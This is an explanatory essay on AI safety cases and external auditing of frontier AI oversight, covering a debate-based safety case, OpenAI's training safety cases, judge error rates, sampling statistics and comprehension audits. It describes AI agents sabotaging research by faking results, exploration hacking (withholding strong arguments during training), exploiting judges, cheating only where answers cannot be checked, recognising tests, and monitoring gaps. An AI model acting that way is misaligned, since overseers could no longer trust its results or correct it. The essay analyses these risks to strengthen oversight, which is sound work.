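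*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases, as safety-critical industries do, to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model can't break into a hospital's network. The evidence might be that the model failed all 40 of the company's hacking tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the tests were easier than a real network and the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. A careful safety case also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the argument, such as the model having failed on purpose. An outside reviewer can then accept that the model failed the tests but reject the argument that this shows it can't break into the hospital's network.

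This kind of argument stops working once a model is able to do the damage. The company then has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model wouldn't try, and either argument depends on how well the company supervises the model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers for borrowing the idea of a safety case while departing from established practice. In other industries, engineers use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system at release, when correcting a fault may mean retraining the model.

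### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to prove if it relied on debate. All four authors worked at UK AISI, and one, Geoffrey Irving, had co-written the original debate proposal.

They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and after perhaps 12 hours the agent sends back a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument mainly addresses the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results, and it rests on four claims.

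| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good play is feasible, and signs that the agent isn't holding back | A reliable way to detect holding back |
| An agent that debates well gives mostly correct answers | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Knowledge of judges' systematic errors |
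| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Records showing that training continues often enough | A method for settings where a few errors are too many |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how sabotage could happen, and a calculation of the likely number of bad actions | Assurance against subtle or coordinated sabotage |

Buhl and colleagues call the first gap, exploration hacking, a major one. A model might avoid certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a particular counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Its performance would then level off and look like the best it could do. One possible test is to train one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, training probably hasn't left many strong replies unused. Nobody yet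 knows how to turn such tests into a guarantee.

The second claim is difficult because the company can't check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an ideal procedure in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. This procedure would be impractical to run, but a company could try to prove that debate reaches nearly the same verdicts. Prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished when they wrote, supplies part of that proof for stable arguments.

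Even the ideal procedure could be wrong. A debater might use "safe" to mean "passes the tests" in one subclaim and "does no harm" in another, and judges who see only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Judges may also share a bias. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, but training would reinforce any answers that judges favor because of a shared bias.

For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1 per cent of them are bad, an average of ten. If sabotage needs 50 bad actions to be effective and the errors are independent, effective sabotage will almost never happen. But if the errors cluster, one run in five could contain 50 bad actions and the other four none, with the same average. To make such sabotage harder, the developers keep training the agent as it works, and a separate checker debates the finished paper several times.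 They use the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument they sketch is not strong with current techniques. The sketch is still useful to an auditor because it breaks "our oversight works" into smaller claims, some of which an outsider could start testing now.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has since adopted the idea for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would address part of the complaint about timing, since the company would have to make its case while it could still change the training.

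The accompanying guidelines advise developers to clean up training tasks that reward cheating, keep agents' records where nobody can alter them, and set up alerts that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

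OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The blogger thezvi isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice.

By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names two bodies that may review or oversee its decisions, an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither is an outside auditor. The four organisations that OpenAI invited in that month are closer to being outside auditors. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes their work as complementing its safety cases.

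### What companies use in practice

An auditor can test debate only at a company that uses it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They make this claim in passing and don't describe searching for counterexamples.

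The claim fits what companies have published about debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Google DeepMind's debate training, for instance, was a research experiment on mathematics problems. But AI already does some of the supervising. Anthropic published its method of training on AI feedback in 2022, and OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data in 2024. OpenAI's new guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that such graders are used in training, although a grader can be a simple test program instead of a model.

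AI feedback helps when human supervision is scarce. But if the supervisors are outmatched, a company would also have to show that its rating model can judge a more capable system, and using AI feedback in production doesn't show that. Bodkin and colleagues are therefore probably right about protocols designed for outmatched supervisors, unless a company uses one without disclosing it. An auditor starting now would mostly examine AI graders, critics and monitors.

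### What an auditor could measure now

An auditor can count those systems' errors when the right answers are known. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 solutions to programming problems, half of them wrong, and gives them to the company's AI judge. The judge approves 40 of the 500 wrong solutions, or 8 per cent, and rejects 25 of the 500 correct ones, or 5 per cent.

The share of approved work that is wrong depends on both these rates and how often the model makes mistakes. If 10 per cent of the model's solutions are wrong, about 0.9 per cent of those the judge approves will be wrong. If half are wrong, about 7.8 per cent of those the same judge approves will be wrong. A standard should therefore specify how hard the tasks are as well as the judge's permitted error rate.

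The auditor could also test the critic alone on the same solutions. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. If a company's critic and judge each get 85 per cent right, the critic probably adds little.

Both results could change as the model learns to exploit the judge, so the auditor should repeat the tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training. In DeepMind's experiment without a critic, an auditor who saw only the model's reward would have thought training was going well even after accuracy had begun to fall. To repeat the tests, an auditor needs the checkpoints and a set of problems that the company hasn't trained on. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo selected checkpoints, so such access is possible.

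A standard could set limits on these measurements, such as requiring that a judge approve no more than 5 per cent of wrong solutions at any checkpoint. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and it could propose such limits. Someone else would then have to decide whether the companies had made the limits too easy to meet.

### When nobody has the answers

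A judge that passes these tests may still fail on the work where a company most needs oversight. Buhl and colleagues list this as a reason their own safety case might not hold, because human judgement that is accurate in mathematics may be less accurate where nobody can check the result.

There are several reasons to expect a difference. The test covers only problems that people can solve, perhaps with a lot of time, because someone had to find the answers. In mathematics, a critic can point to the specific step that is wrong. If the question is instead which of two research projects is more promising, a model might win by appealing to a preference that all the judges share. A model might also learn that cheating fails on checkable problems and cheat only on the others.

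For questions without known answers, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether the judges' decisions look reasonable and whether the judges show known biases. An auditor could also plant faults in real work. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments, to see whether the company's oversight would catch it. The auditor knows where the fault is even if nobody knows what the experiment should have found. But planted faults, like the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT, test only for faults that someone has thought of.

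METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review in July and August 2026. They found several flaws in its monitoring system, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose any removals.

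### How many checks are enough?

Finding a flaw proves that oversight can fail. Showing that it rarely fails takes a lot more work. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of an agent's actions at random, checks them all and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate p is 1 per cent, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Higher rates make a clean sample even less likely, so an auditor who finds no failures can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

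AI agents take so many actions that even a low failure rate can produce many failures. A rate of 1 per cent over ten million actions would mean 100,000 failures. To support a claim that the rate is below some small level, an auditor needs a number of clean checks roughly equal to three divided by that level.

| Checks without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million actions |
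|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

If each check took ten minutes, three million of them would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 280 people. An AI system could do the checking much faster, but then the auditor would need evidence that this system was reliable too.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose the 300 actions come from only 30 tasks, ten from each, and an agent that cheats on a task cheats in all ten actions. The auditor has then made only 30 independent checks, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. The sample must also resemble the agent's future work. A clean record from quiet weeks is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in a week when it gets access to a new system.

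The other assumption is that the auditor labels every action correctly. An auditor who recognises only half of all failures has to double the upper limit on the failure rate, so 300 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 2 per cent. If the auditor can never recognise some type of failure, no number of checks will put an upper limit on its rate.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage one failure can do. A company might tolerate 100,000 badly formatted reports but not a single AI system escaping from its data centre. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to settings where serious harm would require many bad actions, and they concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be used in such settings.

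### An auditor who can't follow the work

The labels are likely to get worse as models improve, because the auditor may be as outmatched as the company's own overseers. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's researchers had to depend on unreliable AI agents to read transcripts, even though people could still more or less understand the systems that produced them.

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure helps less as the gap in capability grows. His example of a case where disclosure would help is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its methods are a trade secret, but a statistician could assess them if a court ordered their release. For frontier models, he argues, even full access to a model's internal parameters and training records would not solve the problem.

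Rost compared six ways of governing AI and rated all of them himself, so he offers his findings as hypotheses. The most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest rules, such as voluntary promises by companies, and he can't tell how much of the trouble the weak rules caused. Better rules would clearly help an auditor who lacks access, but they would help less if the auditor has every record and still can't tell a sound experiment from a sabotaged one.

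Models that recognise a test also weaken its evidence, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges about its own results.

### Testing the staff

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues published a proposal for what they call comprehension audits. Auditors would examine whether a company's staff understand the AI-produced research they approve, a question auditors can still judge.

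Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues worry that people will approve this code without understanding it, and they looked for indirect evidence in open-source AI projects. Regular contributors to these projects typically submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the earlier level for code with detectable AI use and 46 per cent for other code.

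Reviewers may be giving about as much attention as before, but spreading it over more code, so each line gets less. If they wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate of comments per line would fall to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. Frontier companies' private code may also differ from open-source projects.

A comprehension audit would work as follows:

1. Auditors with long-term access to the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs.
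2. They study the work and call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain the design, the code and the results. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person must understand each important aspect.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company pauses the work and any release that depends on it until the staff can show that they understand it.

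After repeated failures, a whole department could lose permission to release anything. The staff could appeal, and the company couldn't punish individuals for a bad result.

Such an audit could catch the missing permission check in the 10,000-line program. An auditor would only need to ask which part of the program checks whether a user may delete files. If nobody knew, the team would fail the audit, even if every AI reviewer had approved its own part.

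Auditors can run a small number of audits because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. If staff don't understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, again assuming independence. If they don't understand 5 per cent of it, the chance is only about 58 per cent. Auditors looking for rarer failures would have to rely more on warning signs.

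Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier company, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature. They suggest a pilot in which a failing grade wouldn't restrict development, so the pilot wouldn't show whether a company would stop work because of one. The shortage of independent evaluators would also limit these audits.

A company could also pass with its model's own behaviour largely unexamined. The staff have to understand how they trained the model and what their tests found, but they don't have to explain why it acts as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team could explain its training methods very well and still have produced a model that deceives its users.

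If AI research became too hard for anyone to follow, honest auditors would have to fail nearly all of it. The company could then slow down until its staff caught up, or weaken the audits to keep pace with its competitors. Bodkin and colleagues recognise this temptation and think the strongest protection would be an outside requirement on all the competing companies.
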